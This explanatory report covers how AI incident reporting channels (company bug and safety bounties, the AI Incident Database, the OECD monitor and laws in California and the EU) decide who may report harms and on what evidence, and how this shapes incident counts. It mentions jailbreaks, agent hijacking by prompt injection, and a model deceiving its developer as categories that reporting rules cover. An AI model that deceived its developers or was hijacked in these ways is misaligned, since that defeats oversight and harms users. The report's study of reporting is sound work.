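# Who may report AI harms, and on what evidence: how intake rules shape incident counts

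## What a report must pass before it counts

AI incident reporting means collecting accounts of harm in which an artificial intelligence system played a part. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have run reporting systems for decades to find faults and keep them from recurring. AI companies take complaints from users, and some pay outsiders who find flaws (a "bug bounty"). Volunteers and research groups run public databases of AI incidents. Regulators and complaint offices also take reports under various laws, few of them written with AI in mind. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that, as of November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had a reporting mandate specific to general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots. New York has since passed a law that takes effect in 2027.

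Researchers and officials often cite counts of AI incidents that disagree. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public archive built from contributors' submissions. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards". Both draw largely on news, probably on many of the same stories, so much of the gap comes from how each one collects and defines its entries. Intake is the stage at which a channel receives a report and decides whether to accept it, and the rules at this stage help determine what any count contains.

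### Who may report, and what they must show

Standing, the term courts use for the right to bring a case, here means being among those whose reports a channel accepts, even if the channel is just a web form. The evidentiary threshold is what a report must show before the channel accepts it. Under California's law on frontier models (the most capable ones), a report must include the date, a short plain statement, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to the statute text on CounselStack. Most of this is easy to supply, but the reasons are hard because only a few grave kinds of event qualify. Once a report is in, staff triage it, which means sorting it by validity and urgency.

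An obliged reporter is a person or organisation that the law requires to report, while a permitted reporter may report but need not. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that Article 73 of the EU's AI Act places the duty on providers, the companies that supply the systems. In California, frontier developers must report, and any member of the public may report through the same mechanism. Whether reporters are obliged or permitted affects the evidence as well as the number of reports. A provider usually holds the logs and knows which model was running, but may never learn what a user did after closing the chat. The user's family knows what the user did but has no logs. Even inside companies, automatic detection misses some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated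 monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Broadly, an incident is an event in which an AI system is said to have caused or helped cause harm. Each reporting channel narrows this definition differently. A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet; the AI Incident Database calls this an "issue".

The boundaries between these terms differ from one channel to the next. Suppose a fraudster clones a relative's voice, and a bank employee stops the victim from sending money. The AI Incident Database would count this as an incident, because its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) admits "near harm" events. The OECD would call it a hazard, because *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "incident" for actual harm and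 excludes near misses. The AI Act's "serious incident" also requires actual harm. California's "critical safety incident" mostly does too, with an exception for a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Whether a rule counts near misses can greatly change the total, because near misses can far outnumber harms. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% did major harm. Excluding the harmless events would have cut that hospital's count by more than four-fifths without any change in patient care.

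The last term is the causal standard, which is how strong the link between system and harm must be for a report to count. It can range from suspicion to proof. The OECD and the AI Act both accept harm that a system leads to "directly or indirectly", and the AI Incident Database requires that the system be "implicated". Channels also differ in when they collect information about causes. In the European Commission's draft template for serious incidents, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, reporters give only the likely cause at first and leave root causes to a final report. Under the OECD's reporting framework, they state from the outset whether the AI was the direct cause or a contributing factor.

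### An invented test case

The following case is invented. It serves as a fixed example to which the rules of different channels can be applied.

A 19-year-old in Portugal stops taking a prescribed epilepsy drug on the advice of a general-purpose chatbot, and has a seizure. The 19-year-old's mother has screenshots of the conversation, in Portuguese, but she has no logs and does not know which version of the model produced the answer. No newspaper has covered the case.

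The report describes actual harm, so it is neither a near miss nor a hazard. The mother is not the user and her child is an adult, so she may lack standing with channels meant for customers or patients. Her screenshots may show the advice but not the hours of conversation before it, and without a model version the company would struggle to reproduce the answer. Stopping an epilepsy drug can bring on a seizure, but people who take their drugs as prescribed have seizures too, so the cause is uncertain. A channel that accepts reasonable suspicion could take the report as it stands, but one that requires proof would need medical records and probably the company's logs.

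### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Formal rules are only part of what keeps a harm out of a public incident database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to get in.

The first is detection, which means that the harm happens and someone can notice it. A seizure is hard to miss, but *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that slower harms such as growing dependency or subtle persuasion rarely produce a discrete event that anyone could report. The second is attribution, when someone recognises the harm as an AI failure. In the test case, a doctor might just note that the patient had stopped the medicine, and the chatbot would come up only if the family mentioned it.

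Recording requires that a record of the harm exist and survive. In this case the record is on the phone, and it survives as long as nobody loses the phone. Disclosure requires that the record reach someone who reports it. The mother may not know that any reporting channel exists, and companies that know of a failure often have reason not to report it.

The fifth filter is capture, or whether the database picks up the report. The OECD monitor finds its cases in reputable international news outlets, through a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A case that no news outlet has covered does not get in, even if there are good screenshots of it. Reliance on the press also skews which cases get in. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors,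 lists the over-representation of large, English-speaking AI companies among its limitations. The sixth filter is scope, or whether the report fits the database's definition of an incident. The Portuguese case would probably pass, since the OECD definition includes injury to a person's health.

Mengesha and colleagues write that biases at these stages "compound multiplicatively". For example, suppose there are two kinds of harm, A and B, each with 10,000 true events, and that an event passes each stage with probability 0.8 if it is kind A and 0.4 if it is kind B.

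| Events left after | Kind A (0.8 at each filter) | Kind B (0.4 at each filter) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Attribution | 6,400 | 1,600 |
| Recording | 5,120 | 640 |
| Disclosure | 4,096 | 256 |
| Capture | 3,277 | 102 |
| Scope | 2,621 | 41 |

If two harms, A and B, are equally common but reports of A are twice as likely to pass each of six filters, A will appear in the database 64 times as often as B (2⁶ = 64). Anyone who ranked the two by database entries would conclude that B was hardly a problem.

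The probabilities are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. Real filters would also differ in strictness. The direction of the effect is realistic, though, because the same features tend to help or hurt a case at several successive filters. Mengesha and colleagues' easy case is a chatbot in the United States whose shocking output goes viral and draws a public statement from the company. Their hard case is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where English is not the main language. No single claimant can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the operator eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. The test case falls somewhere between. Its harm is sudden and has an obvious victim, which helps it pass, but it happened in Portuguese and the press did not see it.

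The same arithmetic limits what better intake rules can do. Rules on standing, evidence and definitions act mainly on disclosure, capture and scope. If reform raised those three pass rates from 0.4 to 0.8 for kind B and left the others alone, the database would go from 41 entries to 328. That is still an eighth of what kind A gets, because most of the missing cases disappeared before anyone thought of filing a report. But a single bad rule can exclude nearly all events of a given kind. If a kind of event passes five filters at 0.8 and the sixth at 0.01, about 33 out of 10,000 events become entries, fewer than the 41 for kind B before reform.

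### Why a rising count is ambiguous

The six filters together give the probability that a harm ends up in the database. Under-reporting is the other side of this, the share of real events that never become reports. The count also depends on how much people use the system, known as exposure, and on how often use leads to harm:

recorded count = exposure × harm per use × probability of being recorded

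Suppose people hold 100 million medical conversations with a chatbot in a year, one in 100,000 ends in harm, and 2% of the harms reach a database. That makes 1,000 harms and 20 entries. The next year there are 40 entries. Use may have doubled, the chatbot may have become twice as dangerous, or greater interest from journalists may have doubled the share of harms that reach the database. Use could also have tripled while harm per conversation fell by a third, in which case the chatbot is safer than before even though twice as many people are getting hurt. The count alone can't distinguish changes in use, in the rate of harm and in the rate of reporting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about databases that lack mandatory reporting.

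Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate exposure from the rate of harm for one real harm, in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts in US users who had sought support, or failed to discourage them. They extended figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT to other chatbots. They estimated that conversations in which users sought such support rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Exposure tripled and harm grew about 1.7-fold, so the share of conversations with a harmful response fell by nearly half.

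Over the same two years, matching cases of individual people in the AI Incident Database rose from two to six. In the identity, this threefold rise is the product of a threefold rise in exposure, a factor of 0.56 for harm per conversation, and a factor of about 1.8 for the chance of being recorded. The last factor is only an illustration, because the counts are so small and the database cases are much graver than the typical bad reply. The other two factors are also uncertain. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated the error in their estimates, "more exposure, less harm per exposure" received 58.6% of the weight and "unclassifiable" received 31.6%.

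Dividing an incident count by exposure corrects for growth in use, but the result still depends on both the harm per use and the chance that a harm is recorded. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, makes this adjustment for frontier AI as a whole. Its index of incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while its index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by over 80%. Trout and colleagues read this as a sign of more reliable systems, but caution that three annual data points cannot establish a trend. They also suspect that under-reporting to the AI Incident Database is growing as AI failures become too ordinary for the news. If so, part of the fall reflects a smaller share of incidents being recorded.

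The identity also assumes that one harmful event makes one entry, which is often untrue. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether repeats of the same failure, or one model's harm to many people, should count as one incident or many. The OECD monitor groups news stories in a rolling four-day window, so a case that returns to the news months later can appear twice, but some entries in the AI Incident Database each cover hundreds of instances of a harm. If the chatbot in the test case had given the same advice to 50 other patients, the count might rise by 51 or by one.

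### What different kinds of evidence can show

Rule texts are the easiest evidence to find. They establish who is formally allowed to report and what a report must contain, but not whether anyone reads it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores whether an official channel exists, whether rules oblige anyone to report, and whether near misses are covered. A separate item scores whether officials have published records of handling specific incidents since 2024.

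Individual cases show how staff apply the rules, including rules that don't mean what they seem to. Such cases are a poor guide to what is typical, because outsiders can study only those that have already passed most of the filters.

Finding out what a count misses requires a second measurement that does not depend on the same filters, which an official register can sometimes provide. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and to state each year how many miles the cars drove. Abraham and colleagues used that mileage to turn incident counts into a rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly count was essentially flat while incidents per million miles fell slightly, though the decline could be due to chance. There is no public equivalent of the mileage report for chatbots.

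## Company channels: bug bounties, safety bounties and user complaints

An AI company holds its system's logs and can change the model, so it is a natural first place to report a harm. Researchers who find flaws can submit them to a bug bounty. Google has run one since November 2010, and OpenAI opened one in April 2023. Ordinary users usually get a feedback button, a web form or an email address.

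### Security flaws and harmful answers

Bug bounties were first developed for security flaws, which let people access systems or data they should not be able to reach. A chatbot may tell a patient to stop taking a medicine even if it has no such flaw and is running as its engineers built it. Companies mostly handle the two kinds of problem separately, and they treat the people who report them very differently.

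Under Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026, someone who reports a possible security flaw can expect an acknowledgement within three business days, an evaluation and a best effort at updates. The policy excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), harmful content and hallucinations. It gives an email address for reporting these but sets no deadline for a reply. OpenAI (2025) assigns security flaws found by outsiders a number on the CVE list, a public register of software vulnerabilities.

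*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including the form OpenAI's users can use to report content. That form has six to nine required fields, roughly as many as Google's security form, but it covers fewer kinds of information than any of the other systems. Of the four company forms, it was also the only one with neither a route to public disclosure nor a process for sharing reports with other organisations. A user's complaint therefore stays with OpenAI unless the user also sends it elsewhere.

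Google's chatbot has a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) tried it and report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that they found no acknowledgement and no way to follow up. Google also has a form for unlawful content, where it warns users that filing a report does not guarantee action. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a report of a serious jailbreak to SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, and got only an automated response. Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so both have an interest in better treatment for outside researchers. However, anyone can check their description of Google's button.

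Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* is a partial exception. It pays nothing for most content problems, but researchers can report them through the same portal as security flaws, under the heading "AI derived harm". Wei and Heim found that some developers have no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms do not always capture what happened.

### The rules compared

The table compares the companies' main programmes. The standard of proof listed for Google comes from an earlier version of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in use in 2025. The "bio bounty" is a private OpenAI programme for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon.

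| Programme | Who may submit | Proof asked for | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bug bounty | Researchers registered with HackerOne, a bounty platform | Steps that reproduce the flaw, and a working demonstration | Out of scope; email address |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Researchers who apply to a public programme | A 50% success rate for hijacked agents; "plausible and material harm" for other harmful agent actions | Jailbreaks out of scope; some direct routes to user harm considered case by case |
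| OpenAI bio bounty | Applicants and invited researchers, under a confidentiality agreement | A jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety test | In scope for that test only |
| Google AI reward programme | Users with a security finding, but not anonymously | A bug that clearly qualifies as a security or abuse issue | Out of scope; feedback within the product |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty | "Eligible" security researchers | Reproduction on the latest version; conversation ID requested | Usually no award; accepted as "AI derived harm" |

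Programs described as public still restrict who may report. Anthropic excludes anyone on a sanctions list and anyone who lives in a country that the US government has sanctioned. Microsoft sets further conditions in its general bounty terms. Longpre and colleagues found that only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. One was Anthropic's form for disclosing vulnerabilities, which is separate from its paid bounty. Employees who want to report on their own company rely on separate protections under employment and whistleblower law.

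Confidentiality rules determine whether a report can reach a public database. In its policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have its written confirmation. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. Researchers may still report similar flaws to other companies. OpenAI's 2023 rules, which BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty* reproduces, required researchers to keep details secret until OpenAI authorised disclosure, typically within 90 days. OpenAI may have changed these rules since.

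The private safety programmes are stricter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote OpenAI's terms: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies.

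Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who follow its policy in good faith, and Microsoft has a separate "Legal Safe Harbor" document. OpenAI's 2023 rules authorised testing within the limits of the policy. These promises are written for security research. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful answers can break a company's usage policy, and that the legal protection may not clearly apply where the programme excludes jailbreaks.

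### What the safety bounties changed

In August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was about to test one, by invitation only. Its next round, in May 2025, was also invitation-only. Limiting the number of participants let the company give timely feedback, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

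OpenAI took a similar approach to biological risks. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) accepted applications for three weeks, covered one model and offered up to $25,000. In July 2026 OpenAI turned the programme's successor into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. These programmes offered payment for reports of harmful model behaviour, but only for a narrow class of extreme risks and only to a small group of approved people.

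The larger change came on March 25, 2026, when OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty for problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Most of its scope concerns agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing or handling files. A report that an outsider's text can hijack a user's agent qualifies only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. Reports of other harmful actions by an agent qualify if they show plausible and material harm. The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account controls, even if no user is harmed.

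OpenAI's bounty still excludes general jailbreaks, rude language and information easily found with a search engine. The company may reward a flaw outside the listed categories, on a case-by-case basis, if the flaw gives a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

In 2026 Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who criticise most of these schemes, describe this one as unusually open. Anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, publish once the timing is agreed, and tell other affected companies. The programme pays nothing and covers only this kind of misuse.

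By late 2026, a researcher who could reproduce a safety flaw had more places to report it than two years earlier, including some open to anyone, but people hurt by a chatbot had gained very little. The safety bounties reward demonstrations of what a system could be made to do, so they mainly collect reports of hazards. An injury may help show that a hazard is serious, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reward.

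The exclusion for information available elsewhere, which Google's earlier abuse rules also contained, shows how far the rules focus on misuse. It makes sense when the concern is a criminal looking for instructions, who gains little from a chatbot that repeats a public web page. It makes much less sense for bad advice, because a patient who stops a medicine on a chatbot's advice is no better off if the same advice is on a forum.

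### Why a one-off harm is hard to reproduce

Asking for reproduction steps makes sense for ordinary software because the same input usually triggers the same fault. An engineer can follow the steps to find the cause, then repeat them after the repair to check whether it worked. The requirement also helps companies reject false reports with little effort, which matters more now that they receive so many machine-written ones. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes how such reports contributed to the freeze on Google's open-source bounty.

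Chatbots are less regular. They usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer many times and then a dangerous one. Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one out of every 1,000 conversations about a certain drug. A tester who tries 20 times has about a 2% chance of seeing it even once, and would need roughly 700 attempts for an even chance. But if people hold a million such conversations a year, the chatbot gives that advice about 1,000 times. No tester could get near a 50% success rate, although the number of people at risk is large. (OpenAI applies its 50% rule only to hijacked agents, where an attacker is trying to produce the fault on purpose.)

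A harmful answer is harder to reproduce when it comes late in a long conversation, because each answer depends on what came before. A user may have spent hours describing side effects, lost sleep and a distrust of doctors. A tester who types only the last question into a new chat leaves all of that out and may get good advice. Even a full transcript may not be enough if the chatbot also drew on stored information about the user.

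Longpre and colleagues note that users of online software often can't see which version they are using, and that an issue may be impossible to reproduce once the company has fixed it. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how it was accessed and the location. Most of the reporting systems in the comparison asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

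Some rules explicitly require a current model. Microsoft pays only for flaws that can be reproduced on the latest version of Copilot. OpenAI dropped GPT-5.5 from its bio bounty after July 27, 2026 and kept only GPT-5.6. This is reasonable for a bounty, since the company is paying for information it can use to make repairs. It is a poor rule for a record of harm, because it would exclude harm that happened before a model was fixed or replaced.

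Microsoft asks researchers for the conversation ID, which should let its staff look at the original exchange instead of trying to recreate it. That would suit a one-off harm much better, if the company still has the conversation and the user agrees. Reviewers can also judge a report by how often the flaw occurs. Longpre and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where participants prepared statistically valid reports of flaws and an independent panel settled disputes. This method accounts for randomness, but it requires many trials, so it is of little use to someone with a single conversation.

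Bounty programs also count differently from incident databases. Anthropic rewards only the first reproducible report of a flaw, and pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. If one fault hurt 50 people and all 50 reported it, Anthropic would pay at most one bounty. That is a fair way to pay for discoveries, but the number of bounties paid doesn't measure how many people were harmed.

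### The case for shared reporting

The best-known proposal for reform is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre of MIT and more than 30 other researchers. Its premise is that a company's own staff and hired testers can't find every flaw in a system that hundreds of millions of people use, and that outsiders will find many of them. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), Longpre complained that outsiders' reports either get lost in a developer's inbox or end up on social media, and that neither ensures that the flaw gets fixed.

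The researchers proposed a standard flaw report, so that reporters would know what to include and companies could reproduce and sort what they received. Reporters would follow good-faith rules, such as doing no harm to users and respecting privacy. The researchers also wanted a central body to pass reports on to every affected company and keep a public record of flaws and repairs. The argument for a central body is that flaws often transfer between AI models with similar training data or design. At present, the company that receives a report has little reason to tell its competitors.

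Their third request was for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) had already split this into a legal promise not to sue and a technical promise not to close researchers' accounts. Its central condition was that the company should not be the only judge of good faith, and it named Anthropic and Meta as having kept that power. Anthropic's policy of May 2026 still reserves "final and sole discretion", although it adds that the company will generally presume good faith in anyone who follows the rules. The policy makes no promise about accounts. A researcher whose work depends on access to the model might well fear losing an account more than being sued.

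On July 1, 2026, some of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that implements part of the plan. Anyone can use it to report any flaw or incident in a general-purpose AI system, and an early question is whether harm has already happened. Six fields are required, and people who can supply more detail can fill in up to 30. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more. FLARE-AI prepares a single report for all of them, but at launch it could deliver the report to only a few.

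FLARE-AI makes reports easier to write, but companies and other recipients can still reject them under their own rules. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates to future research. They consulted 49 experts and watched security researchers file reports on real flaws, but these people already knew what a flaw report looks like, so the work doesn't show whether a worried parent could fill in the form. The safe harbour also favours professionals, since a person who was using a chatbot in the ordinary way when it caused harm has done nothing that needs protection.

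### Why companies keep the scope narrow

When Google launched its AI reward programme in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model behaves in ways its makers did not intend). SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that a vulnerability programme is not "the right format" for problems with content, though the company still encourages people to report them. A bounty works best for a fault that one team can fix, and Google says content problems take long-term work across several disciplines.

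Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They are probably right about some jailbreaks. Bad medical advice is harder to block this way, because a filter that blocked every discussion of stopping a drug would also block good advice.

Even the limits of Google's scope are unclear. SecurityWeek reported that Google excluded jailbreaks and prompt injections, in which hidden or hostile text redirects a model. Longpre and colleagues, who looked at the form in January 2026, found that three of Google's four categories of prompt attack were in scope. If specialists describe the same rules this differently, an ordinary user is unlikely to know where a report belongs.

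There is also a serious argument for secrecy, because criminals could use a published jailbreak before the company fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. They would allow a limited period of silence, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected companies, followed by a general account of the finding. That seems to suit the danger better than a ban that continues after the fix.

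They also suspect that the company, less creditably, wants to avoid a written record of a known risk because it could help someone sue. Legal scholars have warned about this incentive, but an email could just as easily go unanswered because the safety team is overworked.

The companies' stated reasons are good reasons not to pay for every bad answer, but much weaker reasons not to acknowledge a complaint. Sending a receipt with a reference number would commit a company to very little, and would let the person who complained show later that the company had been told.

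### What the companies have published

Most of the available figures are about money. In 2023 OpenAI offered up to $20,000 for a security flaw. Pringle (2023) reported that most payments were between $200 and $300 and that verdicts came within about two hours. By November 2026 the maximum was $172,000 including bonuses, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The safety bounty started at up to $7,500 for severe and consistently reproducible issues, SecurityWeek reported.

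Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products by October 2025. Microsoft's standard awards for Copilot flaws run from $250 to $30,000 and depend partly on the quality of the report. A critical code-injection flaw earns $30,000 with a high-quality report and $10,000 with a low-quality one.

Counts of reports are scarcer. *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty to Catch AI Abuse*, a machine-written news summary from Particle.news, reports that OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 issues between April 2023 and March 2026. Without the number of submissions, that figure can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate. It also covers only security flaws, so it doesn't show how many users complained about harmful answers or what happened to their complaints.

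### The test case

The mother in Portugal would probably not qualify for a bounty. Anthropic's sanctions rule would not exclude her, but its programme does not cover harmful answers. Anthropic also accepts safety issues by email, but asks for enough detail to replicate the problem, which her screenshots alone may not provide. OpenAI might consider the case a direct path to user harm, but she would need to identify a flaw with a discrete fix, and "the chatbot gave bad medical advice" is unlikely to be enough. For Microsoft's consumer Copilot, she could report the case as "AI derived harm", ideally with a conversation ID, which she could get only with her child's help. In its Copilot for business, Microsoft lists factually incorrect content among the issues that typically earn no award. With Google, she could use only the thumbs-down button, again in her child's account, or the form for unlawful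 content. OpenAI's content form looks like the easiest option, because it is meant for general users and requires relatively little information. OpenAI would then have her report, but no public database would include it unless she submitted it there herself.

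## Public incident databases: what they accept and who submits

Anyone may submit to the AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative that opened in November 2020. On its *About* page, the editors ask people to submit an event even when they are unsure it qualifies. But submissions are published documents about the harm, such as news articles or court filings, so people have little to submit if nobody has written about their case.

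### The AIID's tests

Two editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, decide what goes into the database. In their guide, revised in October 2026, a report is a source document, and an incident is the editors' short account of one event, which may draw on a single report or dozens.

Atherton and McGregor ask five questions about each new incident. Did a specific event happen? Does the source show that an AI system was involved, even if nobody knows the exact model? Did the system help cause the harm? Was there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience? Does at least one source support the essential facts?

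To judge the system's part in the harm, editors apply what lawyers call a but-for test, asking whether the same thing would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The system need not be the main cause or have malfunctioned. The test still excludes some stories that have AI in the headline. If a company gathers employees' data for an AI programme and exposes it through ordinary lax access controls, the database excludes the leak because the AI did nothing to cause it.

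A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it is an incident if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't count, because the safeguard is part of the system. Other cases are less clear, since the guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and workflows. An employee assigned to monitor an AI agent and stop it could be considered either outside the system or part of it.

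Under the guide, editors should also normally exclude forecasts, general criticism of a product, benchmark failures, routine outages and security demonstrations that nobody has exploited from the incident collection. Most findings from the companies' bounty programmes would therefore be "issues" at best, even if the researchers were free to publish them. Thousands of complaints about a chatbot outage don't make it an incident unless the outage did real damage, for example by interrupting emergency care. Less serious harm can also qualify, such as short-lived damage to someone's reputation.

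When a chatbot invents a legal citation, the mistake is normally just a product error if a lawyer catches it in a private draft, but it becomes an incident if the lawyer files the draft with a court. The court record then supplies both the date and the document. A chatbot that invents a drug dose in a private conversation may do more damage, but it leaves no such public record.

Atherton and McGregor classify research that reports a pattern without identifiable cases as an issue rather than an incident. A survey that found thousands of people following dangerous medical advice would not add to the incident count, but a news story about one of those people would add one. This is reasonable for an archive of events, but it makes the count a poor guide to how common a harm is.

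### What counts as a source

The submission form asks for a document's web address, title, author, publication date and full text. When editors create a new incident, they choose a "baseline" report to establish what happened. They prefer official or primary documents, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company's disclosure. Their next choice is independent reports with clear sourcing, followed by specialised or local coverage with facts unavailable elsewhere. First-hand social media posts rank last. Editors use one when it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it, and they try to avoid screenshots whose origin they can't trace.

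The AIID does not require proof. Its editors record public allegations without ruling on them, and write "allegedly" or "reportedly" where needed. Court filings rank among the best sources, even though a complaint in a lawsuit gives only one side's account. The same account in a private email to the editors would not count as a public source. The evidentiary threshold is therefore mainly that the account be public, and a harmed person can meet it by suing, interesting a journalist or telling the story in public.

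The rule is reasonable because readers can check an entry against its sources, and two editors could hardly investigate private claims from all over the world. But it also brings publishers' biases into the database. Besides the tilt towards big companies and English-language news, Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries and spectacular events are probably over-represented, and that harms inside private organisations may be missing. The Federation of American Scientists says the incidents that the AIID and the OECD collect from the media are likely a small fraction of the total.

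### Who submits

Mengesha and colleagues count 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database (AIID), 4,932 from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. The average of about 40 per named contributor is misleading because two people made most of the submissions. On the AIID's public leaderboard, which lists the same 934 anonymous reports, Atherton has 3,336 submissions, or 57% of the total, and Khoa Lam, a former data editor, has 417. The other 121 named contributors submitted fewer than ten each, on average. Atherton is also credited with 902 new incidents, about three-fifths of those in the database.

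The AIID is open to everyone, but its coverage depends heavily on what one editor finds. A single editor is likely to apply the rules more consistently than a hundred volunteers would, and can look for neglected cases. Under the guide, editors should search local outlets and use non-English search terms when they can. Most contributors just send in articles they happen to come across, according to the database's correspondence with them, though some use keyword alerts, language models or Google Translate to find more.

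The drawback is that the count partly measures one person's working hours. If Atherton's share of new incidents in a typical year is also about three-fifths, doubling the number he finds would raise the annual total by about 60%, even if no more incidents had occurred. A long absence would lower it.

The database is gaining contributors more slowly than incidents. When Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed the collection in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), it had 96 named submitters and just over 750 incidents. By spring 2026, the number of incidents had nearly doubled, while the number of named submitters had risen by 28%. Editing takes time too, and the *About* page lists teams at Georgetown University and UC Irvine that have collected large numbers of incidents still waiting for entry.

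### How "issues" split from "incidents"

During the AIID's first two years, its review queue accumulated reports that described a danger but no harm. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second tier for them, called "issues". The idea comes from computer security, where a vulnerability gets its own record before anyone exploits it. One of the paper's examples is a news story about how slight changes to street signs could fool image-recognition software. It was an issue rather than an incident because nobody had used the trick to cause a crash.

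Facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians was a harder case. The database had received at least nine reports, and the editors held them all back until someone could point to a known misidentification. They could have treated the system's existence as a harm to Palestinians' privacy and their right not to face discrimination. But Palestinians might argue that the checkpoints' human operators would cause harm with or without the system, and then the case could fail the but-for test. If classified as issues, the reports could at least appear in the database.

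On the database's blog, McGregor and colleagues explain that the choice between the two tiers usually depends on whether someone alleges a harmful event. How journalists write therefore affects the incident count, because an article that describes a victim can produce an incident, while one that warns about the same system produces an issue. The paper also supports having a lower tier because, if countries begin to punish companies for hiding incidents, a company could disclose a problem as an issue first and settle the classification later.

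The paper also introduced "variants", new events with the same system, causes and kind of harm as a known incident. With variants, editors don't have to process thousands of similar chatbot failures one by one. Variants can also lower the incident count, because injuries to many people may be recorded under a single incident number.

The rules have kept changing since. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* page describes the editors' criteria as adaptive, with a growing set of rules. The October 2026 guide clarifies, for example, that editors may record an influence campaign as one incident and a notable event within it as another, which can raise the count. Counts from different years may therefore be based on slightly different rules.

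### Uncertain cases

Even with two tiers, some cases fit badly. Paeth and colleagues describe several kinds, including harms with no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families, and many children went into foster care. It is unclear exactly when the harmful parts of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm to the families could be said to have ended. The editors recorded one incident, though each family's experience could also count as a separate incident.

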